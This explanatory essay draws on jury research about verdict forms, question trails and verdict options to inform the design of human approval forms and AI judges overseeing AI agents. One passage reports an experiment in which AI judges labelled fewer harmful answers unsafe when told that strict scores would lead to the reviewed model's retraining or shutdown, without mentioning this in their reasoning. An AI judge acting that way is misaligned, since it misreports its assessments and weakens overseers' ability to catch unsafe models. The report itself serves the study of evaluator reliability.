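| He acted with malice or reckless disregard | 35 (49.3%) |
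| He did not prove that the statement was true | 59 (83.1%) |

Most jurors sided with her on three of the four points, and 49.3% did on the other. Under "all must pass", a juror had to side with her on all four to find for her, so at most 49.3% could. If the answers had been independent, about 19% would have found for her (0.676 × 0.676 × 0.493 × 0.831). The actual figure was 38%, because jurors who sided with her on one point tended to side with her on the others.

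Of the jurors given general forms, 76% found for her. Because forms were assigned at random, probably only about half of this group would have said that she had proved malice. Many of them therefore seem to have found for her without proof of malice. They may have let strong evidence of harm make up for weak evidence of malice, much as a weighted sum would. Or the question about malice may have raised doubts among the jurors who were asked it, as the burden-of-proof explanation suggests. The general forms didn't ask about malice, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

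### The discursive dilemma

When several people vote, it also matters what they vote on. Suppose two colleagues, Omar Reyes and Ines Falk, join Lee in reviewing a later merge. It must meet two requirements, and they disagree about both:

| Reviewer | Affects only duplicates? | Has a backup? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reyes | Yes | No | No |
| Falk | No | Yes | No |
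| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The merge runs if the software counts the votes on each requirement, but stops if it counts the votes on the merge as a whole. Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Philosophers call this the **discursive dilemma**.

Iuliano (2014), in *Jury Voting Paradoxes*, shows that the form of the verdict can change who wins. A special verdict counts votes on each question, and a general verdict counts votes on the outcome. In Iuliano's example, six jurors decide by simple majority on a contract claim that requires five elements. Each element wins by five votes to one, but a different juror dissents each time, so only one juror accepts the whole claim. The plaintiff wins on a special verdict and loses by five votes to one on a general verdict.

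The dilemma can't arise if every answer has to be unanimous, but many US states let civil juries decide by a majority. In *Fritz v. Wright*, a 2006 case about a fall, Pennsylvania required ten of the twelve jurors to agree. Ten agreed that the plaintiff's own carelessness had not been a substantial cause of his harm, and a different group of ten agreed on damages of $51,300. The state's supreme court upheld the award, ruling that any ten jurors were enough on each question. Iuliano lists courts in Louisiana, Nebraska and New Jersey that have accepted the same principle, but finds it odd that liability should depend on the verdict form.

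The courts' position is easier to defend than Iuliano suggests. If Lee's group votes on the merge as a whole, it will turn down a request even though a majority found that it met each of the two requirements, and the employee who made the request will have nothing to correct.

### The lottery paradox

A single juror can run into a similar problem. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this **lottery paradox** in 1961.

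Iuliano imagines a juror who is 60% sure of each of two elements. Each one is more likely true than not, so the juror answers "yes" twice, and on a special verdict the defendant is liable. But if the elements are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the juror thinks the defendant is probably not liable. With five elements at 85% each, the chance that all five are true is 44%. To be more than 50% sure of all five, a juror would have to be about 87% sure of each.

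These figures depend heavily on the elements being independent. In a particular case, a partial link between the elements can be enough to remove the paradox. In the two-element example, the combined figure passes 50% if accepting one element makes the juror more than 83% sure of the other. Links that strong are plausible, because elements of one legal claim often rest on the same witnesses. Iuliano argues that the paradox survives unless the elements are completely linked, which is true in the sense that some levels of confidence will still produce it under any partial link.

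*Diverging Decisions?* also cites a legal objection from the scholar Clermont, who argues that the standard of proof applies to each element, so jurors should not merely answer an overall question. On that view, a juror who is 60% sure of each of the two elements should find the defendant liable, and the general verdict produces the wrong result.

### Iuliano's remedy

Iuliano wants courts to use the general verdict with written questions instead of the special verdict, and proposes two changes to the procedure. First, the questions should be conditional, so that a juror who answers "no" to one must also answer "no" to all that follow. Second, if the jury answers "yes" to every element but finds for the defendant, the judge should explain the conflict and ask the jurors to reconsider. They may then change their answers or resubmit the same ones.

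Conditional questions remove the discursive dilemma. Falk, who doubts that the merge affects only duplicates, would have to answer "no" on the backup as well. The vote on the backup becomes two to one against, and the merge stops, as a majority wanted. But the record now suggests that the merge was stopped for lack of a backup, although two of the three reviewers believe there is one. If the questions came in the opposite order, the record would suggest that the duplicates were the reason. The method reaches the right decision by requiring some false answers, which defeats much of the purpose of asking the questions.

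Written questions alone don't solve the lottery paradox. Iuliano admits that the answers can still override the general verdict under Rule 49(b), which brings the paradox back, and says judges should never use that option. The remedy therefore works only if the general verdict prevails when the jurors stand by both their answers and their verdict. But then the answers don't control the outcome, and a jury that acted out of sympathy for the defendant would look the same as one that had reasonable doubts about the elements taken together.

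Lee might tick all five requirements and still reject the merge for a good reason. If she is 85% sure of each, she may be less than 50% sure that all five are met. But if all five are essential, a reviewer who records that there is no backup and then approves the merge has made a mistake or decided to ignore the rule. An approval form could therefore accept a rejection when every requirement is ticked, but query an approval when one is marked as unmet.

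Both paradoxes predict that special verdicts will produce more wins for plaintiffs, because each element can be found proven on its own even when all of them together would not be. In the 2025 experiments, the special form produced fewer. The discursive dilemma couldn't arise in the first experiment, where nobody voted as a group, but the lottery paradox could have. Both paradoxes are logically sound and may distort particular verdicts, but in these experiments something stronger favored defendants.

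Iuliano also considers asking jurors how sure they are of each element, so that the judge can combine the probabilities, but rejects the idea because people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. The method may suit AI judges better. Jev reports a probability for each answer, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that these probabilities closely matched its accuracy on yes-or-no criteria. Someone would still have to work out how closely the criteria were linked before combining the probabilities.

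### Telling jurors where their answers lead

A jury with a special verdict form may not know what the judge will do with its answers. American lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether to tell the jury, most recently over accidents in which both sides were partly to blame. In many states, the jury assigns each side a percentage of the fault. A plaintiff who is 30% at fault receives 70% of the damages. But a plaintiff whose share passes a threshold, usually around half, receives nothing, so one percentage point can determine whether the plaintiff receives half the damages or none.

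Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, tested how knowing about the threshold affects jurors' decisions. They filmed a four-hour trial based on a real case in Indiana. Dawn McKey, aged 16, had turned onto a main road in front of a delivery truck and suffered severe brain injuries. She sued the pizza company that ran the truck, and the state over the dangerous junction. The jurors were 489 students on seven campuses, in juries of six or seven. In 39 juries, nobody knew about the threshold. In the other 45, the judge and Dawn's lawyer told the jurors that she would get nothing if she was more than 50% at fault.

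| | Uninformed juries | Informed juries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average fault of both defendants | 34.4% | 44.0% |
| Average fault of the pizza company | 16.3% | 29.3% |
| Average fault of the state | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Juries that awarded Dawn money | 30.1% | 40% |
| Average award in those juries | $3,164,273 | $2,606,234 |
| Average over all juries, including those that awarded nothing | $973,622 | $1,029,186 |

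Informed juries assigned clearly more of the fault to the defendants, and all of the increase went to the pizza company. Afterwards, 37.6% of informed jurors agreed that the threshold had influenced them to do this. Dawn also won more often with informed juries, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Her average recovery hardly changed, because the informed juries that found for her awarded less.

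The threshold itself had a much larger effect on damages. It reduced Dawn's average award from the uninformed juries by almost a third, from the $1,414,629 that the same answers would have given her without it to $973,622.

These results come from students judging a single case. Each audience watched one version together, so differences between audiences may have contributed to the results. The threshold was also unlikely to change who won, since uninformed juries put Dawn's fault at about 66% on average. Knowledge of the threshold might matter more in a closer case.

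Supporters of keeping jurors uninformed about the effect of their answers argue that jurors should find facts without steering towards the result they want. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 1890 that jurors must not consider how their answers would affect the parties. Illinois adopted a similar rule for the fault threshold in 1995, but its legislature did so to lower the cost of lawsuits to businesses and other frequent defendants. The state's supreme court struck down the whole law in 1997, mainly because of other provisions.

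Opponents reply that jurors will guess at the consequences anyway, and may guess wrong. Where the threshold for barring damages was exactly 50%, uninformed juries often split the fault evenly, not realising that this apparent compromise left the plaintiff with nothing. Wisconsin responded by raising the threshold slightly, so that an equal split no longer ruled out damages, but still didn't let jurors know about the rule. In Colorado, an appeals court decided in 1974 that jurors should know the effect of the law. The state's supreme court reversed this, and the legislature then sided with the appeals court. Opponents also argue that a percentage of fault is partly a moral judgment, which people can't make sensibly without knowing what follows from it.

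Leibman and colleagues' results support the fear that informing jurors changes their findings, but not the Illinois legislature's hope that keeping them uninformed would save defendants money. Nobody can say which juries divided the fault more accurately, because the case has no correct percentage. But the even splits are a strong argument for informing jurors, since in those cases not knowing probably led them to a result they didn't want.

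### Reviewers and hidden weights

If the company's software hid its weights and cut-off from Lee, she would be like an uninformed juror. She might tick "no backup" and assume this would stop the merge, only for it to go ahead because the rule was "four of five". If she knew the rule, she could prevent that, but she could also abuse it, for example by ticking a doubtful item to push a colleague's request over the cut-off.

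In the usual arrangement that Zhang and colleagues describe, an AI judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the criterion's weight. Some evidence favours keeping AI judges uninformed. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences of their verdicts. Some versions of the sentence said that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model that had written the answers, and another said that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges were usually more lenient when given such a sentence. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful answers that one judge labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to release. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning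 found no mention of the consequences. The experiment tested information about the fate of the model under review, not about weights, so it supports hiding weights only indirectly.

Human reviewers need different treatment if the company expects them to take responsibility for the result. The software could hide the weights while Lee fills in the list, then show her the outcome and let her object before the merge runs. It would be harder for her to steer her answers toward the result she wanted, but she could still catch an approval she never meant to give. The software would have to keep her original answers, since she might go back and change them after seeing the outcome. The jury evidence is a reason to try this with reviewers, but it can't show how often they would use the chance to object, or whether they would use it well.

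## Questions in a set order as a guide to the decision

A question trail can guide a jury without its answers having any formal effect. In England and New Zealand, the judge in a criminal trial can give jurors a written trail to work through in private. They still return a general verdict, and the court never sees their answers. According to Comiskey's *Tempest in a Teapot* (2016), Austrian jurors instead answer yes or no to each written question and give no overall verdict.

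The first argument for a trail is that jurors' memory is limited. Comiskey points out that people can hold at most seven items in working memory, and often only four, while jurors may hear the law just once, over a few hours. In an English study by Cheryl Thomas that Comiskey describes, more than half of the jurors thought the judge's directions were easy to understand, but only 31% fully understood them. With a written summary, 48% did.

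### A question trail for self-defence

Suppose Tom Reed is on trial in New Zealand for punching Carl Voss outside a bar. Reed says he thought Voss was reaching for a knife, but Voss was reaching for his phone. The question trail below follows the structure of Courts of New Zealand's *Male assaults female where self-defence is raised (Section 194 Crimes Act 1961)* but leaves out the questions specific to that offence.

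| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are you sure that Reed punched Voss? | Not guilty. Stop. | Go to 2. |
| 2. Given what Reed thought was happening, are you sure that he was *not* defending himself? | Go to 3. | Go to 4. |
| 3. Are you sure that a punch was an unreasonable response to the threat he thought he faced? | Not guilty. Stop. | Go to 4. |
| 4. Are you sure that he meant to punch Voss? | Not guilty. Stop. | Guilty. |

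Before they answer question 2, the jurors must decide what Reed believed. Suppose they think he may well have expected a knife, and that one punch would be a reasonable response to a knife. They answer "yes" to question 1 and "no" to questions 2 and 3, then acquit him without reaching question 4, even though there was no knife.

The questions incorporate several legal rules, so the jurors don't have to learn them separately. The prosecution must disprove self-defence, which is why question 2 has the word "not". It must do so beyond reasonable doubt, which is why the jurors have to be "sure". The law judges Reed on the situation he thought he was in, even if he was mistaken, so questions 2 and 3 refer to what he thought. In Victoria University of Wellington's *verdict on jury reforms*, Yvette Tinsley, a member of the team whose recommendations New Zealand's courts adopted, says the aim is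 to "take the law out of the jury's decision-making". The questions can't do this completely, because whether a punch was unreasonable is partly a moral judgment.

Some trails leave much more of the law to the jurors. Comiskey describes a Canadian trail for murder in which one question is whether the defendant had the state of mind that murder requires. The trail doesn't define that state of mind, so jurors know to consider the point but get no help deciding it.

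English trails account for doubt in the wording of the answers. AOL's *Questions for jury to consider in case against Ben Stokes* (2018) reproduces the trail from the trial of the cricketer Ben Stokes and another man, Ryan Ali. The first question was whether the defendant used or threatened violence, and the jurors could answer either that they were sure he did, or that he didn't or may not have. Three of the four questions could lead to "not guilty", so an acquittal alone wouldn't show which question the jurors had doubts about.

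A small mistake in the wording of a question can reverse the burden of proof. In *Stepanicic v R* (2015), heard by the Court of Appeal of New Zealand, a burglar who had injured a police constable said he had been defending himself. One question on the trail was whether the jurors were sure that he had used force *to defend himself*, when it should have been whether they were sure that he had *not*. Jurors who thought he might have been defending himself, but weren't sure, would have answered "no" and rejected his defence. The judge had explained the burden correctly aloud, but the jurors had only the trail with them in the jury room. The court quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial.

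Approval forms carry the same risk. Suppose Dana Lee has doubts about a database merge. She will stop it if she must say whether she is sure it is safe, but let it through if she must say whether she is sure it is harmful. A company could also turn its policy into a question of fact, as the New Zealand trails do with the law. "Is there a backup from the past day?" is easier to answer correctly than "Is the change adequately reversible?"

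### Do trails improve understanding?

The largest experiment on question trails is Spivak, Ogloff and Clough (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*. It involved 1,007 adults whom courts in Victoria, Australia, had called for jury service. The participants received one of four kinds of legal directions:

- standard directions;
- directions in plain language;
- a checklist;
- "fact-based" directions, which used a question trail.

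*Asking the right questions* (Spivak, 2017), an earlier thesis on the same experiment, adds that participants sat through a one-day simulated trial in groups of 10 to 12. The researchers tested whether participants could put the law into their own words and whether they could apply it.

Before any discussion, people with standard directions paraphrased the law less well than people in each of the other three groups, so clearer language may account for much of the improvement in paraphrasing. The trail had a more distinctive effect on how well people applied the law. Before discussion, its users scored higher than everyone else on true-or-false questions, but not on multiple-choice ones. After discussion, they scored higher on the multiple-choice questions too.

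The later result matters most for juries, which always discuss the case, but it is the least certain. The researchers tested people after discussion only when time allowed, and groups that finished early may have differed from the rest. If discussion brings out the benefits of a trail, Lee may gain less from one because she works alone. Clough, Spivak and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Judge as Cartographer and Guide* that a trail may give a group a framework for its decision and keep it to the issues in dispute.

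Jurors in real trials showed a similar pattern. *The Impact of Fact-Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law* (Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues, 2020) compared 287 jurors from 45 trials in New Zealand, where judges used trails, with 176 jurors from 41 trials in Australia, where judges gave standard directions. The New Zealand jurors were better at applying the law to short cases with clear answers, but no better at recalling or recognising it. The researchers allowed for differences in education, trial length and the readability of the directions, but they couldn't randomly assign jurors to a country, so some other difference between the court systems may have contributed.

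Smaller experiments have had less consistent results. Comiskey describes one in which 183 mock jurors watched the trial of a mother for killing one of her triplets. Jurors with a trail did better than those with written directions on complex legal questions, but worse on simple ones. An earlier experiment on self-defence found nearly the opposite. A flowchart combined with spoken directions helped people define self-defence, but didn't significantly help them apply it to new cases. McKay, Nolan and Smithson (2014), in *Effectiveness of Question Trails as Jury Decision Aids*, found only limited benefits among 92 mock jurors, and for some offences the trail made them less confident. Lower confidence may be warranted if the trail reveals real difficulties that a juror would otherwise overlook.

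Reviewers of this research disagree about what Wiener and colleagues found when they tested several kinds of death-penalty instructions on 665 people. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of the evidence, reports that the trail significantly improved understanding. Comiskey reports that it raised accuracy by 6%, but that this was not statistically significant. Both report that simplified instructions worked better, and Comiskey puts that improvement at 15%.

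### Do trails improve verdicts?

A juror can apply the law correctly in a test and still reach the wrong verdict in a trial. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff therefore compared verdicts from 45 New Zealand trials that used fact-based directions with those from 41 matched Australian trials that didn't. They measured how often the judge agreed with the jury, which is only a rough guide to accuracy because judges can be wrong too. Agreement was no higher in New Zealand, although they had expected it to be, especially on guilty verdicts. The New Zealand jurors did rate their own understanding of the judge's directions higher than the Australian jurors did, and higher ratings predicted more agreement.

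If trails improve understanding, and understanding leads to agreement, agreement should have risen. It may have risen, but by too little to detect in 86 trials. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 85%, for example, would have required about 250 trials in each country. Alternatively, understanding may not have caused the agreement. In an easy case, jurors are likely to feel that they understand the directions, and the judge is likely to agree with their verdict, whether or not they have a trail. Thomas's results also show how far jurors' ratings of their own understanding can differ from their actual understanding. So far, there is fair evidence that trails help people apply the law in tests, but no good evidence that they make real verdicts more accurate.

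### Trails that juries don't use

The Scottish Government's review is more optimistic about trails than these mixed results might suggest. It gives little weight to the experiments that found no benefit, because all of them had weaknesses. In some, the main weakness was that the jurors hardly used the trail. James Ogloff, a Canadian researcher, watched recordings of his mock juries and found that few of them used theirs. In an American experiment on DNA evidence, only seven of 20 juries used a decision tree at all. Two tried to work through its questions, but both gave up about halfway when they began to discuss related evidence. In early results from the Australian and New Zealand research, some mock juries also put the trail aside because they couldn't see how it related to the judge's spoken directions.

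The review reasonably concludes that such experiments can't show how well a trail works when jurors use it. But a court deciding whether to hand out trails also needs to know whether jurors will use them. Similarly, a company that puts an optional checklist beside Lee's approve button needs to know whether Lee will use it.

The obvious remedy is for the judge to tell jurors to use the trail, as the judge did in Stepanicic's trial. But this makes it harder to answer the fear in the *Spock* case that a series of questions would push jurors towards a conviction. Comiskey answers that a trail is only an aid and doesn't dictate the order in which jurors discuss the issues. That reassures only if jurors are free to ignore the trail, and then many of them may do so. Directing them to follow it may make it more useful, but also gives the wording and order of the questions more power over the verdict.

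### Stories and favoured results

Jurors may also abandon a trail because people don't naturally judge evidence one point at a time. According to the **story model** of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors build a story about who did what and why as they hear the evidence. They then choose the verdict that fits the story best. By the time they receive a list of legal questions, they may already have a story that answers different questions.

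In a 1988 experiment, Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence about a killing in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's evidence came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict. When the researchers swapped the two arrangements, only 31% did. Evidence was less persuasive when jurors had to assemble the story themselves. The experiment doesn't show that these jurors judged less accurately, since the case had no agreed right answer. It also varied the order of the evidence rather than the order of questions, so it is only indirect evidence against question trails.

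A second theory, **coherence-based reasoning**, holds that the evidence pushes people towards a result, and that the result they begin to favour also changes how they see the evidence. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had students decide a libel case about a message on an online bulletin board. One disputed point was whether such a board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network. The students' views on the separate points were only loosely related before they knew about the case, but had moved into line with their verdicts after they decided it.

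The two theories predict different problems for Lee. On the story model, she reads the agent's request and forms a simple account in which a colleague wanted the database tidied, so the agent found duplicates and now asks to merge them. A question about backups should help, because her account would leave out the fact that no backup exists. But she may rush or skip questions that interrupt the account. If she must answer each question before she reads the whole request, she may also miss the danger of combining two steps that look harmless separately. Her questions should therefore follow the order of events, from what the colleague wanted to what the agent will change and whether anyone can undo it.

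On the coherence theory, Lee completes the whole list, but her answers lean towards the decision she already favours. If she trusts the agent, a backup from last week may seem recent enough. Her answers on each list will tend to be all "yes" or all "no", and vague questions will be the easiest to answer in a way that supports her preferred decision.

No study has tested these predictions on people who approve AI actions, and the jury evidence supports each theory only in part. The two juries that gave up on the DNA questions behaved as the story model predicts, but nobody had specifically directed them to use the questions. Spivak and colleagues' results after discussion suggest that a trail can also work well when jurors discuss the case. In the first experiment in *Diverging Decisions?*, jurors who sided with the maid on one question tended to side with her on the others, as the coherence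 theory predicts. But the special verdict form also changed who won, so many jurors either didn't steer their answers towards a result or didn't know which answers would produce it.

Goldsmith (2023) tested this most directly in *Question Trails*, a thesis on sexual assault cases. In three experiments, people in the United States read a short account of an alleged assault that included irrelevant details favouring either conviction or acquittal. Some then received a question trail, and others received the text of the law. If a trail kept people's attention on the legal questions, the irrelevant details should have influenced the group that had one less. In the first experiment, the trail reversed the bias found in the other group. In the second, it created a bias where the other group had none. In the third, neither group showed any bias. If its effects vary this much, a trail can't be relied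 on to protect jurors from irrelevant details.

Goldsmith also found that most verdicts depended on whether the accused had reasonably believed that the other person consented. Written answers from 50 people showed that many treated an honest belief as automatically reasonable and struggled to imagine someone who was sincerely mistaken but still to blame. Goldsmith then revised the question trail in two ways, and both versions produced more guilty verdicts. When only the language changed, more people decided that the accused had not believed there was consent at all. When the structure changed too, more people accepted that he had believed it but found the belief unreasonable. Although the two revisions would look equally successful from a count of guilty verdicts, the second came closer to correcting the original problem because it led more people to separate honest belief from reasonable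 belief.

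## The allowed answers: yes or no, middle options and graded scores

Changing the allowed answers on a verdict form or approval form can change the result even if the question stays the same. The best evidence about people comes from criminal trials, where lawmakers and judges have added and removed verdicts. Several experiments on AI judges in 2026 compared yes-or-no answers with scales of different lengths.

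### Scotland's third verdict

Until the end of 2025, Scottish criminal juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were acquittals with the same legal effect, and no statute explained how they differed. If jurors cared only about the legal effect, "not proven" would have taken votes only from "not guilty".

The largest test of this is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019. In this experiment, 863 mock jurors on 64 juries watched a film of a rape or assault trial, then discussed it for up to 90 minutes. Half of the juries had two verdicts to choose from and half had three. The researchers also varied the size of the jury and whether it had to be unanimous. They deliberately made the evidence finely balanced, and asked jurors which verdict they favoured both before and after the discussion:

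| Verdict favoured | Before, two verdicts | Before, three verdicts | After, two verdicts | After, three verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guilty | 38% | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Not guilty | 62% | 23% | 69% | 14% |
| Not proven | – | 50% | – | 65% |

Before the discussion, offering "not proven" lowered the share of jurors choosing "not guilty" by about 39 percentage points and the share choosing "guilty" by 10. On balance, roughly four in five of the jurors who chose "not proven" would have acquitted anyway, and the rest would have favoured a conviction.

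The juries' group verdicts don't show this effect. Three of the 32 juries with two possible verdicts convicted, as did four of the 32 with three. With so few juries, only a very large difference would have been detectable. Among individual jurors, the effect was clearer in the assault trial, where 25% of those with two options supported "guilty" after the discussion, compared with 13% of those with three. In the rape trial the figures were 37% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

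Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one by Smithson and colleagues, which the Scottish Government reviews, "not proven" took more votes from "not guilty" than from "guilty". Two others found no significant effect on convictions or acquittals. In a fourth, 35% of jurors favoured conviction when two verdicts were available and 22% when three were, but the number of verdicts mattered only when the evidence was moderately strong. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2019 study also found that most of the "not proven" votes came from "not guilty", and an experiment with about 50 people in each group has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 38% to 28%.

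The experiment can't show whether the third verdict made jurors more accurate, because the two trials had no agreed right answer. Jurors who chose "not proven" often said that the accused was probably guilty but that the prosecution hadn't proved it beyond reasonable doubt. In law, that is a reason to acquit. With only two verdicts, some jurors who thought this may have voted "guilty" because "not guilty" sounded like a declaration of innocence. If so, the third verdict prevented some wrongful votes to convict. But it may also have made it easier for other jurors to avoid a conviction that the evidence justified.

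The third verdict was also easy to misunderstand. According to the Scottish Government, some mock jurors wrongly believed that the accused could face a retrial after "not proven" but not after "not guilty". Mock juries still used it for 24 of their 26 acquittals when it was available. In real Scottish courts in 2017–18, it made up only 17% of all acquittals and 35% of acquittals for rape and attempted rape. The balanced evidence in the mock trials probably explains much of the difference between the mock trials and real courts.

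Scotland abolished the not proven verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026. The justice secretary, Angela Constance, argued in the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* that it was widely misunderstood, denied complainants closure and could leave the accused with a lingering stigma. On the same day, the majority needed for a conviction rose from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. In the mock juries, support for "guilty" after the discussion was highest, at 37%, on juries of 15 with two verdicts and a simple majority. Abolition alone would have produced that system, which suggests why a second change might be needed. The experiment didn't test a two-thirds majority, so it can't show whether the higher threshold offsets the effect of abolition.

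### Adding a lesser charge

A lesser charge gives jurors a milder way to convict, whereas "not proven" gave them a second way to acquit. The lesser charge can draw votes from jurors who would otherwise acquit and from those who would otherwise convict on the more serious charge.

During the Detroit riots of 1967, a white policeman, Ronald August, shot dead Auburey Pollard, a Black 19-year-old, at the Algiers Motel. At August's trial, the judge could have let the jury consider second-degree murder and manslaughter, but told it to choose between first-degree murder and acquittal. The jury acquitted, and many lawyers blamed the missing options. The social psychologist Neil Vidmar then tested the idea on mock jurors with a similar shooting. Kaplan and Simon (1972), in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, report the results:

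| Verdict | First-degree murder or acquittal | With two lesser charges added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acquittal | 54% | 8% |
| Second-degree murder or manslaughter | – | 84% |
| First-degree murder | 46% | 8% |

Adding the lesser charges lowered the acquittal rate by 46 percentage points and the rate of first-degree murder convictions by 38. A prosecutor who wanted a conviction on any charge would therefore want the lesser charges on the verdict form, but one who would accept only a first-degree murder conviction would not.

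In Kaplan and Simon's own experiment, 307 white students read about a driver who had killed a pedestrian. When the only charge was first-degree murder, 76% acquitted the driver, compared with about 60% when it was second-degree murder and 49% when it was manslaughter. With all three charges available, 44% acquitted, which was not significantly different from the result for manslaughter alone. Acquittals thus depended less on the number of charges than on whether one of them was mild enough.

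The effect depended on the evidence. When it pointed to the driver's innocence, almost everyone acquitted regardless of the options. When the driver had been drunk, had run a red light and had a bad record, nine of 21 students still acquitted if first-degree murder was the only charge, but only one of 15 did when all three charges were available. The groups were very small, and the students saw the length of each sentence instead of the legal definition of each crime, so their choices may reflect what punishment they thought was fair more than what they thought the driver had done.

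In the jury experiments, some students seem to have acquitted a driver they thought guilty of something because the only available conviction was too harsh. A reviewer might approve a doubtful request for the same reason. Suppose Dana Lee is reviewing an agent's request to merge databases without a backup. If rejecting the merge cancels the agent's whole task and loses a colleague a day's work, she may approve it because that seems too severe a response to a missing backup. If she could choose "make a backup, then ask again", she could stop the merge with little work lost. The experiments make this plausible, but they didn't involve AI systems.

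### Why the middle attracts

An added option can win votes because some people think it is the best one. A juror who thinks the driver committed manslaughter has good reason to choose that verdict if it is available. But an added option can also change how people see the others. In the simplest theory of choice, each option has a fixed value to the person choosing, so a new option can't change which of two existing ones that person prefers.

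Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, ran five experiments and found two ways in which the other options available affected how people rated an option. People rated an option more favourably when it lay between two others than when it was at one end (the **compromise effect**), and when a similar but clearly worse option was present (the **contrast effect**). Brest (2006), in *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship*, recalls that the researchers compared a choice between two grades of homicide with a choice between three. Simonson and Tversky proposed that shoppers also tend to favour middle options, and named this tendency extremeness aversion.

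Through the compromise effect, a form's designer can influence how often people choose an option by changing the other options. Suppose Lee can choose "approve", "approve with monitoring" or "reject", with monitoring as the middle option. If the choices are instead "approve and skip future checks", "approve" and "reject", plain approval is in the middle, so the effect predicts more approvals. The contrast effect could also increase approvals, because plain approval looks careful beside the option to skip future checks.

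### "Unsure" and "escalate" buttons

The verdict experiments suggest that an "unsure" or "escalate" button would take answers from both "approve" and "reject", and that reviewers might use it heavily in close cases. But they don't establish how often people who oversee AI agents would choose each answer. An important difference is that "not proven" ended the case, while escalation passes the decision to someone else.

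Whether that helps depends on which requests reviewers escalate and what happens next. Take the reviewer from the first section who wrongly approved two of 10 harmful requests and wrongly rejected 19 of 190 harmless ones. Suppose the company adds an "escalate" button, and she uses it for 43 requests:

- one harmful request that she would have approved;
- three harmful requests that she would have rejected;
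- nine harmless requests that she would have rejected;
- 30 harmless requests that she would have approved.

A second reviewer decides these 43. The results could be much better or much worse than before:

| | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Harmless requests rejected (of 190) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No "escalate" button | 2 | 19 |
| Second reviewer makes no mistakes | 1 | 10 |
| Second reviewer approves everything | 5 | 10 |

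In the last case, the button raises the false approval rate from 20% to 50%, because three harmful requests that the first reviewer would have stopped now go to a second reviewer who doesn't stop them. To keep the rate at or below 20%, the second reviewer must stop at least three of the four harmful requests that arrive. This may be hard if the company gives the reviewer 43 extra requests a day and no extra time.

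An "unsure" button needs an equally clear consequence. If the software treats "unsure" as a rejection, the button is just a second way for Lee to reject. If it lets the request go ahead after a delay, she may approve the request without knowing it. Mock jurors were confused about whether "not proven" allowed a retrial, so the form should show the consequence next to the button.

"Unsure" can also mean two things. Some mock jurors chose "not proven" because the evidence fell short, and others because they couldn't choose between two competing accounts. Similarly, Lee might not know whether a backup exists, or she might know that the last one is a week old but be unable to decide whether that is recent enough. In the first case the agent or a colleague can find the missing fact, but in the second more facts won't help and she needs another person's judgment. Separate buttons for "I need more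 information" and "someone else should decide" would let her ask for the kind of help she needs.

When several people vote, there must also be a rule for counting the middle answer. Before discussion, 28% of the Scottish jurors with three verdicts favoured "guilty" and 23% favoured "not guilty". Ignoring "not proven" would have put "guilty" ahead, even though 62% of jurors with only two verdicts favoured "not guilty". Scotland avoided this by requiring a majority of the whole jury for a conviction. A company whose reviewers can answer "unsure" could likewise require a majority of all reviewers for an approval, including those who answer "unsure".

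### Why ties matter

AI judges usually have to give a verdict or a number, and software often uses the answers to choose the best of several items. Items with the same score then become a problem. Suppose an agent proposes four plans for cleaning up the database, and plan A is in fact the best, followed by B, C and D. One AI judge can only accept or reject each plan, while another scores each from 0 to 100:

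| Plan, from best to worst | Accept or reject | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---:|
| A | Accept | 92 |
| B | Accept | 70 |
| C | Accept | 75 |
| D | Reject | 35 |

If A, B and C are all acceptable, the first judge has made no mistake. But the software has to pick one of the three at random, so it picks the best plan, A, only a third of the time. The second judge has put B and C in the wrong order, but the software still always picks A.

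Kendall's tau, a common measure for checking such judges, can hide this difference. It measures how well two rankings agree. Its simplest version, tau-a, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The four plans form six pairs. The first judge has three in the right order and three tied, so its tau-a is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. The second has five right and one wrong, which gives 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Another version, tau-b, reduces the divisor when there are ties. It gives the first judge 3 ÷ √(3 × 6) = 0.71 and leaves the second at 0.67. Tau-b therefore scores the judge that finds the best plan a third of the time higher than the one that always finds it.

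### Five formats and three AI judges

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, studied this problem in the selection of training data. Developers often have an AI judge score a large pool of example answers, then train a new model on the best ones. The researchers took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, nearly four per prompt, and had three AI judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) assess all of them in five formats:

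- accept or reject;
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- a score from 0 to 100;
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt;
- a tournament, in which the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt.

The wording of the task was the same for the first three formats except for the final instruction, and similar for the two comparisons.

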